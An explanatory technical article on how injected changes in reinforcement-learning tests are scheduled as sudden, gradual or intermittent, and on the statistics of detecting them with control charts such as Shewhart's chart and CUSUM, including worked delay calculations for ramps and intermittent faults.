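# Sudden and gradual onset of injected changes in tests of whether agents notice novelty

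## What it means to schedule a change in a test of an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act and rewarding it when the outcome is good. The agent may move a robot arm, land a simulated spacecraft or operate a desktop computer. The conditions it trains under seldom last, because joints wear, sensors fail or the wind picks up. Researchers therefore test whether the agent, or a monitor that watches it, notices that conditions have changed. They deliberately inject a change, called a perturbation, and check whether an alarm follows. The perturbation's schedule determines whether it arrives at full size at once, builds up slowly, or comes and goes.

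The schedule matters because an agent may rely on an alarm to decide when to ask for help or hand over control. An alarm tested only on sudden changes may go off late, or never, when the same changes happen gradually.

### The agent and its loop

An agent might control a robot arm that lifts parts onto a shelf. Time is divided into steps, perhaps a hundred per second. At each step the agent receives an observation (the angle and speed of every joint) and returns an action (a command to the motors), and the physical world or a simulator then produces the next observation. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy. An episode is one run from start to end, here one attempt to shelve a part, after which the arm returns to its starting position. Sutton and Barto, in the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, number the steps of each episode from zero.

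*An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues, 2020) uses the usual notation, in which an agent that takes action a_t in state s_t arrives in state s_{t+1} with probability p(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t). A perturbation changes p (for example, by making a joint stiffer), the sensor readings of the state, or the action before it reaches the motors. In most tests of detection, researchers freeze the policy beforehand, so it keeps applying the rule it learned under nominal conditions, meaning the conditions of its training.

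The agent's own behaviour complicates such a test. A program that sorts photographs does not affect the next photograph, but Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent's action shapes the next state, and through it every later action and observation. When a joint stiffens, the arm lags, the policy pushes harder, and the arm passes through speeds and angles that never occurred in training. A policy that compensates well may also hide the fault for a while. Editing a recording of a healthy run is therefore a fair way to imitate a noisy sensor on a data feed, but a poor way to imitate friction. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for detecting conditions unlike those of training, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) edit stored recordings for five of their nine perturbations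 and apply the other four while the agent is running.

### From anomaly score to alarm

A detector is a procedure that monitors the agent's data stream and can raise an alarm. Its makers fit it on nominal runs, and it then gives each time step an anomaly score, which is higher when the data look less nominal. For the robot arm, a simple detector predicts each joint's next speed from its current state and the motor command, and the score is the gap between the predicted and measured speeds. A detector's reference is the data it treats as normal. The reference is fixed if the makers set it once, and moving if the detector keeps updating it from recent data.

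The threshold is the score at which the alarm sounds. If it is 3, a score of 3.2 sets off the alarm and a score of 2.9 does not. In their paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues set the threshold of most detectors at the 95th percentile of scores from clean runs, so about one step in twenty scores above it even when nothing has changed.

An alarm raised under nominal conditions is a false alarm. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) calculate the false-alarm rate as the share of nominal steps with an alarm, so 50 alarms in 1,000 nominal steps is a rate of 5 per cent. Lowering the alarm threshold leads to earlier alarms but also more false ones.

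Detection delay is the number of steps from the onset of the perturbation, written t*, to the first alarm after it. If friction changes at step 400 and the alarm sounds at step 430, the delay is 30. When no alarm comes, a benchmark may record the number of steps remaining in the episode. In OOD-RL-Bench, where episodes last 500 steps and the onset is at step 166, Mittag and colleagues record 334, so an average delay near 334 mostly reflects episodes with no alarm. A short delay can also be due to chance. A detector that fires on one nominal step in twenty will, on average, fire about twenty steps after any onset even if the perturbation leaves no trace, assuming its errors are independent from step to step (in practice they cluster, which lengthens the wait). A short delay is therefore hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate.

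AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on an alarm threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen perturbed step scores higher than a randomly chosen nominal step, so 0.5 corresponds to guessing and 1 to perfect separation. It does not measure when an alarm would sound.

Scores also rise and fall during an episode for reasons unrelated to any fault, and a slow rise in a clean run looks much like a slow fault. Mittag and colleagues measured this effect by labelling the later part of clean episodes as if it had been perturbed. One detector, which estimates how fast neighbouring trajectories move apart, reached an AUROC of 0.81 on these unperturbed runs. To correct for this, they use a matched-time comparison. They run the simulator twice with the same random seed (the number that fixes its chance events), once with the perturbation and once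 without, and compare the two runs at the same step, such as step 300. The runs diverge after a live fault begins, so the comparison includes all of the fault's later effects.

### The schedule as a formula

Let θ₀ be the nominal value of some quantity, such as the friction in a joint. Its value at step t of a test is

θ(t) = θ₀ + σ · s(t), with 0 ≤ s(t) ≤ 1.

Here σ is the severity, the full size of the perturbation, and s(t) is the schedule, which is 0 before the onset. If friction is to double from its initial value θ₀, then σ = θ₀ and the friction at step t is θ₀(1 + s(t)).

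| Schedule | s(t) from the onset t* on | Friction, as a multiple of nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Step change | 1 | 2 at once, and from then on |
| Ramp over R steps | min(1, (t − t*)/R) | With R = 1,000: 1.001 after one step, 1.5 after 500, 2 after 1,000 |
| Intermittent fault | 1 while the fault is on, 0 while it is off | 2 on some movements, 1 on the others |
| Random walk | Starts at 0; each step adds a small random amount, up or down, within the limits 0 and 1 | Wanders between 1 and 2, and may return to 1 |

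Scheduling an intermittent fault also means deciding what turns it on and off. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues set the probability that a sensor sticks or drops out and the number of steps the fault lasts. One fault in OOD-RL-Bench is on only when the agent chooses a particular action. In some of that benchmark's perturbations, size and schedule are hard to separate. For a stuck actuator, a motor that repeats an old command, "severity" is the probability that the motor sticks at a given step, so a higher severity makes the fault more frequent without changing each occurrence. This makes it risky to compare severities across faults.

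*NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a toolkit for simulators whose conditions vary, splits the problem into two parts. A scheduler determines at each step whether the parameter changes, and a separate update function determines how it changes. A step change is then a single large update, and a ramp is a thousand consecutive updates that each add σ/1,000. The result is the same as with s(t), but the split is more convenient for random walks, in which each value depends on the one before.

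### When a change starts, how fast it grows, whether it lasts

Much of the literature calls all of this "drift" or "non-stationarity", and the words hide separate decisions. The "gradual drift" of OOD-RL-Bench is a ramp that begins at a fixed step. The drift protocol of *Tracking Drift* (2026) includes parameters that change instantaneously at points set in advance. In *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) a drift is a series of small increments at random times, with limits so that gravity, for example, never falls to zero. (In what follows, "gradual drift" always means a ramp.)

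A fixed onset makes runs easy to compare. *ENVS* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer's graphical interface, interrupts each evaluation task exactly once, at the same time for every model, so lucky timing cannot explain a difference between two models. Danesh and Fern instead let the agent run under nominal conditions until a random step and then switch the environment. Random timing stops anyone from tuning a detector to a known onset, but it does not solve the problem of scores that rise over time even in clean runs. If the perturbation lasts to the end of the run, the perturbed steps always come after the clean ones, so such a score still separates the two.

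The change can also occur between episodes. In one set of experiments, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues draw new physical parameters for every episode, such as the length of a pole that the agent must balance. These parameters stay fixed within an episode, so a monitor can't detect the change by comparing the present with the start of the same episode. It needs a reference from earlier, nominal episodes.

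Changes that cover the same range can happen at different speeds, so reporting only the range doesn't distinguish them. *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes three settings that vary the wind force on a simulated two-legged runner along a sine wave between 0 and 20 units. In the continuous setting, the force at step t is 10 + 10 sin(0.005t), which changes by at most 0.05 units per step. The second setting replaces the time inside the sine with a counter that advances every ten steps, 10 + 10 sin(0.4⌊t/10⌋), so the wind stays constant for ten steps and then jumps by up to about 4 units. In the third, the force depends only on the episode number i, 10 + 10 sin(0.5i), and jumps by up to about 5 units between episodes, when the runner is back at its start.

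Injected changes differ in how long they last. The perturbations of Danesh and Fern remain until the end of the run. The changes in *Space-sampled Value Decay* carry over from one episode to the next. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also include a cyclic version, in which a parameter grows by a random amount each episode until it reaches an upper limit, then drops back to its lower limit, like equipment that degrades until somebody replaces it.

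How large a gradual change becomes depends on both its speed and whether it persists across episodes. Suppose friction is set to double over 1,000 steps, starting at step 166 of a 500-step episode. By the end of the episode, the ramp is only a third complete. If the simulator restores the nominal friction at the start of each episode, friction never doubles, and the test is of a milder fault than the settings specify.

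### One joint, three schedules

Friction in real robot joints changes over time. Madsen's Aarhus University thesis, *Joint Dynamics and Adaptive Feedforward Control of Lightweight Industrial Robots*, treats friction as varying with wear and temperature, and builds a controller that adapts to it. The controller improved joint torque prediction by 84 per cent and reduced path-following error by 20 per cent. Good compensation presumably also makes changes in friction harder to detect with a monitor that measures only the path.

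Suppose now that friction in the lifting joint doubles, and that the detector is the simple one above, which scores the gap between predicted and measured speed. In this example, the gap is measured in units of its normal scatter. Without added friction, it follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, independently at each step. Added friction shifts the mean in proportion to the amount added, and doubled friction shifts it to 4. The detector raises an alarm when the gap exceeds 3, so it gives a false alarm about once in 740 steps under normal conditions. These numbers are invented, and they ignore the policy's reaction.

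If the friction doubles at once, the score jumps to about 4 and the alarm sounds on the first or second step.

If friction doubles over 1,000 steps, the average score after 100 steps is only 0.4, well inside the normal scatter. The average does not reach the threshold until step 750, when friction is 75 per cent above nominal. Scatter occasionally pushes a single step over the threshold sooner, and the first alarm typically comes about 160 steps after the onset. That alarm is a lone spike, so an operator who has learned to dismiss lone spikes will wait much longer to respond. A detector that adds up small excesses over time, such as the cumulative sum (CUSUM), is designed for this situation.

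The AUROC falls too, partly because of labelling. Test designers usually mark every step after the onset as perturbed, even when the ramp has hardly begun. Suppose a detector can only guess until friction has risen by half and is perfect from then on. If the run continues for 2,000 steps after the onset, the detector guesses on a quarter of the perturbed steps, and its AUROC is 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.875. The same detector would score 1 on the step change.

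If friction doubles only while the joint is lifting, the score is about 4 during lifts and normal otherwise. The simple detector fires at the first lift, so its delay depends on how soon the policy lifts something. No detector could fire earlier except by accident, because the fault has no effect until then. If lifting takes up one step in five, even a detector that is perfect during lifts reaches an AUROC of only 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, again because the label covers every step after the onset. Averaging helps against noise but dilutes the signal here. Over twenty steps that include four of lifting, the mean score is 0.8, compared with 4 for a permanent fault.

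Whether the detector uses the motor command also matters, because a slow lift may come from a full command on a stiff joint or a gentle command on a healthy one. Mittag and colleagues note that, for the action-dependent fault in OOD-RL-Bench, a detector that uses only states receives scattered anomalies, while one that also uses the action receives a consistent signal each time that action occurs. The policy determines how often the action occurs. In the later paper, Mittag and colleagues excluded such a fault wherever its condition held on fewer than 20 or more than 80 per cent of clean steps. Below 20 per cent there is little to detect, and above 80 per cent the fault is nearly permanent.

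## The mathematics of catching a sudden, a slow and an intermittent change, from 1954 on

The simple detector in the robot-arm example raises an alarm whenever a single score passes a fixed limit. Industrial quality control has used that rule since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories devised the control chart. Inspectors plot successive measurements, such as the diameter of a machined part, and look for a cause when a point falls more than three standard deviations from the nominal mean.

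Here x_t is the anomaly score at step t. As in the robot-arm example, the scores are independent from step to step and have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when nothing has changed. A step change moves the mean to d, so d = 4 for the doubled friction.

Statisticians judge a chart by its average run length, the mean number of readings up to and including the first alarm. This is the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average delay when the change is present from the first reading. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, gives the run lengths of Shewhart's chart. The chart raises a false alarm about once in 370 readings. On average, it catches a shift of d = 3 in 2 readings, a shift of 1 in 44 and a shift of 0.5 in 155. It is slow to catch small shifts because it judges each reading separately, even though forty readings with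 a mean of 1 would be overwhelming evidence if combined.

### Adding up small excesses

In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a remedy in the journal *Biometrika*. His cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + x_t − k), starting from g_0 = 0,

with an alarm when g exceeds a threshold h. Each step adds the new score, subtracts a constant k called the slack (quality engineers call it the reference value), and resets the sum to zero if it would go negative. A chart for changes in both directions runs a second sum on −x_t.

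The textbook chapter gives an example with k = 0.5 and h = 5. The first seven readings come from a process with a nominal mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. From the eighth reading on, the mean is about 56.5, a shift of d = 1.3. None of the fifteen readings falls outside Shewhart's limits of 35 and 65. The CUSUM is 0.14 after the seventh reading and then rises to 1.59, 2.99, 4.35, 4.98 and 5.91, so it passes h and raises the alarm on the fifth reading after the onset. The same sum gives an estimate of 55.2 for the new mean. It locates the onset less well, because in this example noise had kept the sum above zero since the second reading.

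The slack k keeps noise from setting off the alarm. With k = 0, the sum would eventually wander upwards even if nothing had changed. With a positive k, the sum falls by an average of k per step before a change, so it keeps returning to zero. After a step change of size d, it rises by an average of d − k per step. Setting k to half the expected shift makes these two rates equal in size.

A stronger argument for one half comes from the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a reading is under the shifted bell curve than under the nominal one. The logarithm of that ratio for a reading x is

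dx − d²/2 = d(x − d/2).

Apart from the factor d, the CUSUM adds exactly this at each step when k = d/2. For d = 1, a reading of 2 adds 1.5 to the sum, and it is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable after the change as before it. A reading of 0.3 subtracts 0.2. A threshold of 5 therefore corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1 for a change that began at whichever past step gives the highest odds. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026), a set of university slides, traces the choice k = d/2 to this connection with the sequential probability ratio test, which adds up log-likelihood ratios until they favour one of two hypotheses strongly enough.

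The textbook chapter's run lengths for k = 0.5 and h = 5 show how much accumulation helps with steps of different sizes. The last column of the table is for an exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), which adds 20 per cent of each new reading to 80 per cent of the previous average. Its limits give the same time between false alarms as the CUSUM.

| Step change d | Shewhart limit of 3 | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA |
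|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38.0 | 40.4 |
| 1 | 43.9 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 |

For large steps Shewhart's rule is a little faster, and many factories run both charts together.

### The change for which CUSUM is optimal

In 1971 Gary Lorden proposed a definition of the best change detector, which *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli, 2021) takes as its starting point. The change begins at a fixed but unknown step, and a detector may raise a false alarm at most once every 1/α steps on average. The best detector within this limit has the smallest worst-case detection delay over every possible onset and every possible run of data before it. Lorden showed that CUSUM is optimal in the limit of very rare false alarms, and in 1986 George Moustakides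 proved that it is exactly optimal at any false-alarm rate.

Both proofs assume that readings are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. For normally distributed scores, this means a step change of known size. Han and Tsung (2005), in *Comparison of the Cuscore, GLRT and CUSUM Control Charts*, add that the optimum holds only if the actual shift equals the one for which the engineer chose k.

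The theory also gives the shortest achievable delay, which is approximately |log α| divided by the average evidence per step. For a shift d, that evidence is d²/2, so halving the shift quadruples the delay. Halving the false-alarm rate adds only 1.4 steps at d = 1. A single upward CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 gives a false alarm about once in 930 steps, twice the 465 of the two-sided chart. For d = 1, the formula gives this CUSUM a delay of 13.7 steps. The true delay is 10.4 steps; the formula overestimates it because it leaves out a constant.

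Lorden's worst case is an onset when the sum is at zero. Quality engineers sometimes start the sum at h/2 after a repair, in case the repair has failed. In the textbook chapter, this head start reduces the average delay for d = 1 from 10.4 steps to 6.4. So the same detector may take 6 steps or 10 to catch the same fault, depending on where noise had left the sum when the fault began. A benchmark that reports one delay from one onset measures the delay for only one of these starting values.

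Moshe Pollak proposed a milder criterion that averages over the data before the onset but still takes the worst onset. The Russian mathematician Albert Shiryaev had gone further in the early 1960s and treated the onset as random. At each step, a change that has not yet begun starts with a small probability ρ. The detector tracks the probability that the change has already begun and raises an alarm when that probability is high enough. At each step it adds the chance that the change has just begun, then multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio of the new reading. With ρ = 0.001 and d = 1, three readings of 3 in a row raise the probability from zero to 1, then 14, then 66 per cent. Shiryaev's rule gives the shortest average delay for a given probability that the alarm comes before the change.

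His setting resembles a test in which the experimenter draws the onset at random, as Danesh and Fern do. Lorden's resembles a deployed robot whose joint could fail at any time, with no known probabilities for when. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure lies between them. It adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible onsets, as if the change were equally likely at every step, whereas CUSUM uses only the onset with the largest ratio. Liang and colleagues report that its detection delay stays within a bounded number of steps of the optimum under Pollak's criterion, however rare the false alarms.

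The two settings also count false alarms differently, which matters for short episodes. A CUSUM that averages 930 steps between false alarms can still raise one within a 500-step episode. If the fault begins at step 166, as in OOD-RL-Bench, the CUSUM would raise a false alarm before the fault in about one episode in six.

### Rough delays for a step and a ramp

Ignoring the noise gives quick estimates of the delay. After a step change of size d, the sum gains d − k at every step and reaches h after

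h / (d − k) steps.

With k = 0.5, h = 5 and d = 1, the formula gives 10 steps, close to the published 10.4. When d is no larger than k, the formula gives no finite delay, but the published figure for d = 0.5 is 38 because noise eventually carries the sum over the threshold. Han and Tsung proved that the formula is correct in the limit of a high threshold when d exceeds k. When d is below k, the delay grows roughly as e raised to the power 2(k − d)h, so each increase in the threshold multiplies the delay, whereas it only adds to the delay when d exceeds k.

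Now let the mean rise by r at every step, as on a ramp. After n steps it is rn. Until rn reaches k, which takes k/r steps, the average reading doesn't cover the slack and the sum stays at zero. After s further steps, each new reading exceeds the slack by rs and the excesses have added up to rs²/2. That total reaches h when s = √(2h/r), so the whole delay is

k/r + √(2h/r) steps.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a ramp of 0.01 per step takes 82 steps to detect, 50 for the ramp to reach k and 32 more for the sum to reach h. A ramp of 0.001 per step takes 500 + 100 = 600 steps, and the sum stays at zero for the first five sixths of them.

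A delay of 600 steps is long compared with the average time between false alarms at the same settings, which is 465 steps for the two-sided chart and about 930 for the upward sum alone. Even with the upward sum, nearly half of all runs would produce a false alarm within 600 steps if nothing changed. An alarm during such a ramp is therefore weak evidence that the detector responded to the ramp.

The settings are also impractical for a robot that runs at a hundred steps per second, because a false alarm every 930 steps is one every nine seconds. Fortunately false alarms become rarer very quickly as the threshold rises. A standard approximation due to David Siegmund puts the average time to a false alarm of the upward sum at

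(e^(2kb) − 2kb − 1) / (2k²), with b = h + 1.166.

Doubling h from 5 to 10 at k = 0.5 raises that time from about 940 steps to about 140,000 steps, or 23 minutes. The noise-free delay doubles from 10 to 20 steps for the unit step, but rises only from 82 to 95 for the ramp of 0.01 and from 600 to 641 for the ramp of 0.001. A higher threshold adds proportionally little delay on a slow ramp because the sum stays at zero for the first k/r steps, regardless of h.

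Both formulas treat a ramp as endless, whereas the ramp in a test stops at its severity d after R = d/r steps. If the alarm has not sounded by then, the sum goes on growing at d − k per step, and the total delay comes to

h/(d − k) + R(d + k)/(2d).

With k = d/2, the second term is three quarters of R. A rise to d = 1 over 20 steps therefore takes 25 steps to detect, 15 more than a sudden rise of the same size. When a benchmark uses short ramps, most of the extra delay on gradual faults comes from the ramp's length and is weak evidence about the detector. If the ramp stops at a severity below k, the noise-free sum never leaves zero, and any alarm is due to noise.

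### Control charts under linear drift

Tables of run lengths for step changes were common by the 1980s. In *The Performance of Control Charts and Cusums Under Linear Trend* (1984), Bissell objected that factories often used the charts where a real signal might come from a gradual change, and he evaluated the run lengths of several well-known schemes under a linear trend. *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991) compared Shewhart's chart, with and without extra rules for runs of suspicious points, with CUSUM, EWMA and a generalized chart.

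In 1992 F. F. Gan published CUSUM delays under a drifting mean for k = 0.25 and h = 8. The statistician Sven Knoth reproduces them in the documentation of his run-length software (*Compute ARLs of CUSUM control charts under drift*). The chart takes 52 steps on average to signal when the mean rises by 0.01 per step, 187 at 0.001 and 475 at 0.0001. With no drift, its false alarms come about 740 steps apart by Siegmund's approximation. At the slowest rate, the mean has moved by less than a twentieth of the noise after 475 steps, so the drift has only brought forward an alarm that chance would have produced anyway.

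Knoth's documentation also includes a table from Zou, Liu and Wang (2009), *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes*. This table is more useful for choosing the slack because its three charts have the same average time to a false alarm, about 1,730 steps. The last column below adds values from the noise-free formula for comparison.

| Rise per step | k = 0.25, h = 9.66 | k = 0.5, h = 5.62 | k = 0.75, h = 3.90 | Noise-free formula, k = 0.5 |
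|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 345 | 412 | 470 | 1,150 |
| 0.001 | 231 | 275 | 317 | 606 |
| 0.01 | 56.9 | 61.8 | 69.3 | 84 |
| 0.1 | 15.4 | 14.7 | 14.2 | 16 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

The formula works well for fast ramps but greatly overestimates the delay for slow ones. At 0.001 per step, the true delay is less than half the estimate. As the mean rises slowly towards k, the sum tends to fall less at each step, so an ordinary run of high readings carries it further than before. Part of the shorter delay also comes from false alarms, which about a fifth of runs would have had within 412 steps even without drift.

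A smaller slack shortens the time the sum spends at zero. Halving k to 0.25 while leaving h at 5 cuts the noise-free delay from 10 steps to 7 for the unit step, from 82 to 57 for the ramp of 0.01 and from 600 to 350 for the ramp of 0.001. But it also cuts the time to a false alarm from about 940 steps to about 140. Restoring that time takes a higher threshold, as in the table, which removes much of the gain. At 0.001 per step, k = 0.25 is 44 steps faster than k = 0.5, which takes 275. In Zou and colleagues' table, k = 0.25 is slower on every ramp of 0.05 or steeper, and on a sudden change of d = 3 the noise-free delay rises from 2.2 steps to 3.5.

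A test that judges each reading alone takes much longer than the CUSUM to detect the same ramps. A one-sided Shewhart chart with an average of one false alarm every 1,730 steps has its limit at 3.25 standard deviations. By direct calculation, its average delay is about 115 steps when the mean rises by 0.01 per step and about 480 when it rises by 0.001, against 62 and 275 for the CUSUM with k = 0.5. Accumulating readings therefore roughly halves the delay, but the CUSUM still takes more than twenty times as long to detect the slower ramp as a unit step.

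Lateness can be measured by the size of the fault at the alarm or the total damage before it, as well as by the delay in steps. With k = 0.5, the ramp of 0.0005 has reached a size of only 0.2 when the average alarm sounds, compared with 0.6 for the ramp of 0.01 and 1.5 for the ramp of 0.1. If the danger depends on the fault's size, the slowest ramp is therefore the least worrying. If damage builds up over time, as with wear, the order reverses. The excess friction added over all steps before the alarm is roughly 42 units for the ramp of 0.0005, 19 for the ramp of 0.01 and 11 for the ramp of 0.1. If a benchmark reports only the number of steps, readers can't tell which of these two risks a detector controls.

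### Faults that come and go

Suppose a fault shifts the mean by d, but only during a fraction p of the steps. Each step with the fault on adds d − k to the sum on average, and each step with the fault off subtracts k. The average change per step is

p(d − k) − (1 − p)k = pd − k.

The sum therefore grows on average only if p exceeds k/d. With the usual choice of k = d/2, the fault has to be on more than half the time. When it is, the noise-free delay is h/(pd − k). For d = 1, k = 0.5 and h = 5, that is 10 steps for a permanent fault, 20 for one that is on 75 per cent of the time, and 50 for one that is on 60 per cent of the time. At 50 per cent the formula no longer applies, as with a small step change. Noise will eventually produce an alarm, but when p is below k/d the waiting time again grows exponentially with the threshold.

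This matters for the stuck motor in OOD-RL-Bench, whose severity sets how often the motor sticks. If each sticking shifted the score by d = 1, the sum would on average fall slowly at severity 0.4 and rise slowly at 0.6, so detection would improve sharply between these two neighbouring severities.

The break-even condition applies to faults that switch on and off quickly. A single burst longer than h/(d − k) steps, ten in this example, sets off the alarm however long the quiet period before it. Detection therefore depends on the pattern of the bursts as well as on p, the fraction of steps the fault is on. A fault with d = 1 that is on for 4 steps in every 20 adds about 2 to the sum during each burst, and the 16 quiet steps are more than enough to bring the sum back to zero. If the same fault were on for 40 steps and off for 160, p would still be 0.2, but the first burst would set off the alarm.

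Whether a CUSUM detects an intermittent fault also depends on the fault's size. The robot joint of the previous section has d = 4 during lifts, so with k = 0.5 the sum gains 3.5 per lifting step and passes 5 on the second one. A CUSUM detects large intermittent faults like this easily but fails on small ones that come in short bursts, and a worn gear or a loose connector may well start out that way.

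Averaging over a window is an alternative to CUSUM. A moving-sum detector adds up only the most recent w readings, and *Sequential Change Point Detection for PSK Modulation Switching* (2026), a paper on radio signals, defines it in just these terms beside CUSUM, which can add up everything since its last reset. A window needs no slack and stops counting the quiet period from before it, but its length has to suit the fault. The average of w independent readings has a standard deviation of 1/√w. If a fault of size d lasts l steps and the window contains all of them, the fault shifts the average by dl/w, which is

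dl/√w standard deviations.

If the window is shorter than the fault, the figure is d√w. For a fault with d = 1 that lasts 10 steps, a window of 10 gives 3.2 standard deviations. Windows of 5 and 20 both give 2.2, and a window of 100 gives 1.0, which is too small to tell from noise. In the robot example, the twenty-step average of 0.8 is 3.6 standard deviations of such an average, which is less than the 4 reached by a single reading during a lift. An average over only the four lifting steps would have reached 8.

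*Online change-point detection for a transient change* (2021) tests detectors on two temporary faults, one with d = 1 lasting 10 steps and one with d = 0.5 lasting 20. Every detector averaged 500 steps between false alarms, and the moving-sum windows ranged from half to twice the length of the fault. The moving sum did well only when its window was close to that length. A generalized moving sum, meant for faults of unknown duration, was safer, provided the size of the fault was known. The generalized version also beat CUSUM in both cases, so it helps to know in advance that a fault will be temporary. *Detecting an Intermittent Change of Unknown Duration* (2022) belongs to a separate literature on such changes, much of it about signals that appear and then disappear. In a test of agents, a detector's window and the duration of the injected fault need to be reported together, because changing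 either can make a windowed detector look good or bad.

### Why detectors are late on slow changes

Liang, Tartakovsky and Veeravalli supply the theory for changes that do not arrive at full size, letting the distribution keep changing after the onset. They describe each kind of change by a growth function g(n), the average evidence accumulated in the first n steps. The evidence is again the log-likelihood ratio, which CUSUM adds up for a sudden change. In their main theorem, they prove that as false alarms become very rare, no detector can have a worst-case average delay shorter than the number of steps at which g(n) reaches |log α|.

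For a step of size d, g(n) is nd²/2, and the bound reduces to the classical one. For a linear ramp the evidence at step i is (ri)²/2, so

g(n) ≈ r²n³/6,

which grows with the cube of time. After 30 steps, a unit step change has yielded 15 units of evidence and a ramp of 0.01 has yielded 0.45. The ramp has by then reached a size of 0.3, so nearly a third of the full change is in place with only a thirtieth of the evidence. This cause of lateness affects every detector. No choice of settings can extract evidence that the data do not yet contain.

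Tuning a CUSUM to a step change further delays its detection of a ramp, but this part of the delay can be reduced. In the limit that the theorem covers, a detector matched to the correct ramp catches it when g(n) reaches the threshold. The CUSUM with k = 0.5 and h = 5 has a threshold of 5 on the evidence scale, so solving g(n) = 5 gives the matched detector's noise-free delay, which can be compared with the CUSUM's delay from the earlier formulas. An engineer who knows the rate r can also choose a better slack k. Since the time between false alarms depends mainly on the product 2kh, a fair comparison requires holding that product at 5 while varying k. The delay is then k/r + √(5/(kr)), which is smallest at k = (5r/4)^(1/3), where it equals 3k/r.

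| Change | Detector built for this change | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM with the best slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step of size 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 (k = 0.5) |
| Ramp of 0.01 per step | 67 | 82 | 70 (k = 0.23) |
| Ramp of 0.001 per step | 311 | 600 | 323 (k = 0.11) |

For the faster ramp, most of the 82 steps are unavoidable. For the slower ramp, the wrong slack causes almost half of the 600 steps, and a better slack removes nearly all of that excess. In this approximation, a CUSUM with the best slack is only 4 per cent slower than a detector built around the exact shape of the ramp, whatever the rate. The gap is smaller when false alarms are frequent. In Zou and colleagues' table, the actual saving at 0.001 was 44 steps out of 275, because noise had already moved the detector part of the way to an alarm. The gap in the table above is therefore closer to what an engineer would face with a robot that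 must run for hours without a false alarm.

The growth function also determines how much a stricter false-alarm limit raises the bound on the delay. Reducing the rate from one in a thousand steps to one in a million doubles |log α|, which doubles the bound for a step change but raises it only by a factor of the cube root of two, or about 26 per cent, for a linear ramp. Liang and colleagues also study a mean that grows exponentially, and in their example, where it grows by about half at every step, the bound rises from 20.6 steps to 21.4. Someone who expects only growing faults can therefore set a much stricter limit on false alarms than someone who expects sudden ones.

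In practice nobody knows the rate of wear in advance. Liang and colleagues therefore use a generalized likelihood ratio, which tries a range of growth rates and keeps the one that fits best. They proved that this version also reaches the bound in the limit, and in simulations its delay was close to that of the detector with the correct rate. However, it needs more computation. Page's sum needs only its previous value and the new reading, and each return to zero makes the earlier data irrelevant. With a growing change, one large reading may make an early onset more plausible than a late one, so the detector has to keep and recheck old data. Liang and colleagues limit the computation by searching only a recent window.

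How long the window must be depends on the kind of change. For the exponentially growing mean, windows of 12, 25 and 100 steps gave nearly identical delays, because the latest readings provide most of the evidence. For a change that fades after the onset, short windows were clearly worse. If the shift in the mean fades in proportion to one over the square root of time, the total evidence grows only logarithmically, and detection becomes extremely poor even with a perfect model of the fault.

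Fading changes matter for controlled machines because a controller that corrects a fault also removes the evidence of it. Han and Tsung make this point about factories, where a constant fault in a process with feedback control reaches the monitor as a shift that varies over time, often a spike followed by a smaller lasting shift. The same happens when a monitor scores the gap between predicted and measured values, as the simple robot detector does, if the prediction uses recent measurements. The anomaly score can therefore follow a different schedule from the injected change, so a step change in friction may not produce a step in the score.

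Han and Tsung simulated two such cases, with 10,000 repetitions and about 870 steps between false alarms. In both, the mean starts at 1 at the onset. In the first case it then settles at 1.25, and CUSUM needs 7.8 steps on average to detect the change. In the second it falls towards 0.25, and CUSUM needs 128. They also tested the Cuscore chart, a relative of CUSUM that weights each reading by the pattern the engineer expects. With the correct fading pattern, it detected the second change in 69 steps. With the growing pattern it took 160, so a detector built for the wrong pattern can do worse than an ordinary CUSUM. Han and Tsung's generalized likelihood-ratio chart is less sensitive to a wrong pattern, taking 126 steps with the fading pattern and 135 with the growing one.

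Other methods designed for gradual change have given encouraging results. Zou, Liu and Wang compared five charts under drift, including EWMA and CUSUM, and found that a likelihood-ratio chart designed for a linear trend was the best overall when false alarms were rare. *Cusum charts for preliminary analysis of individual observations* (1997) derives a CUSUM for readings already collected from the most powerful test for a linear trend. It outperformed its competitors on trends and on the other kinds of change in the comparison. *A Change Dynamic Model for the Online Detection of Gradual Change* (2022) models a gradual transition between two stable states. In its example, two methods that assume a sudden change each placed a single change point roughly in the middle of the transition, much later than the onset found by the new model. They also treated the transition as complete while it was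 still under way, which could lead an operator to recalibrate a machine before conditions have stopped changing.

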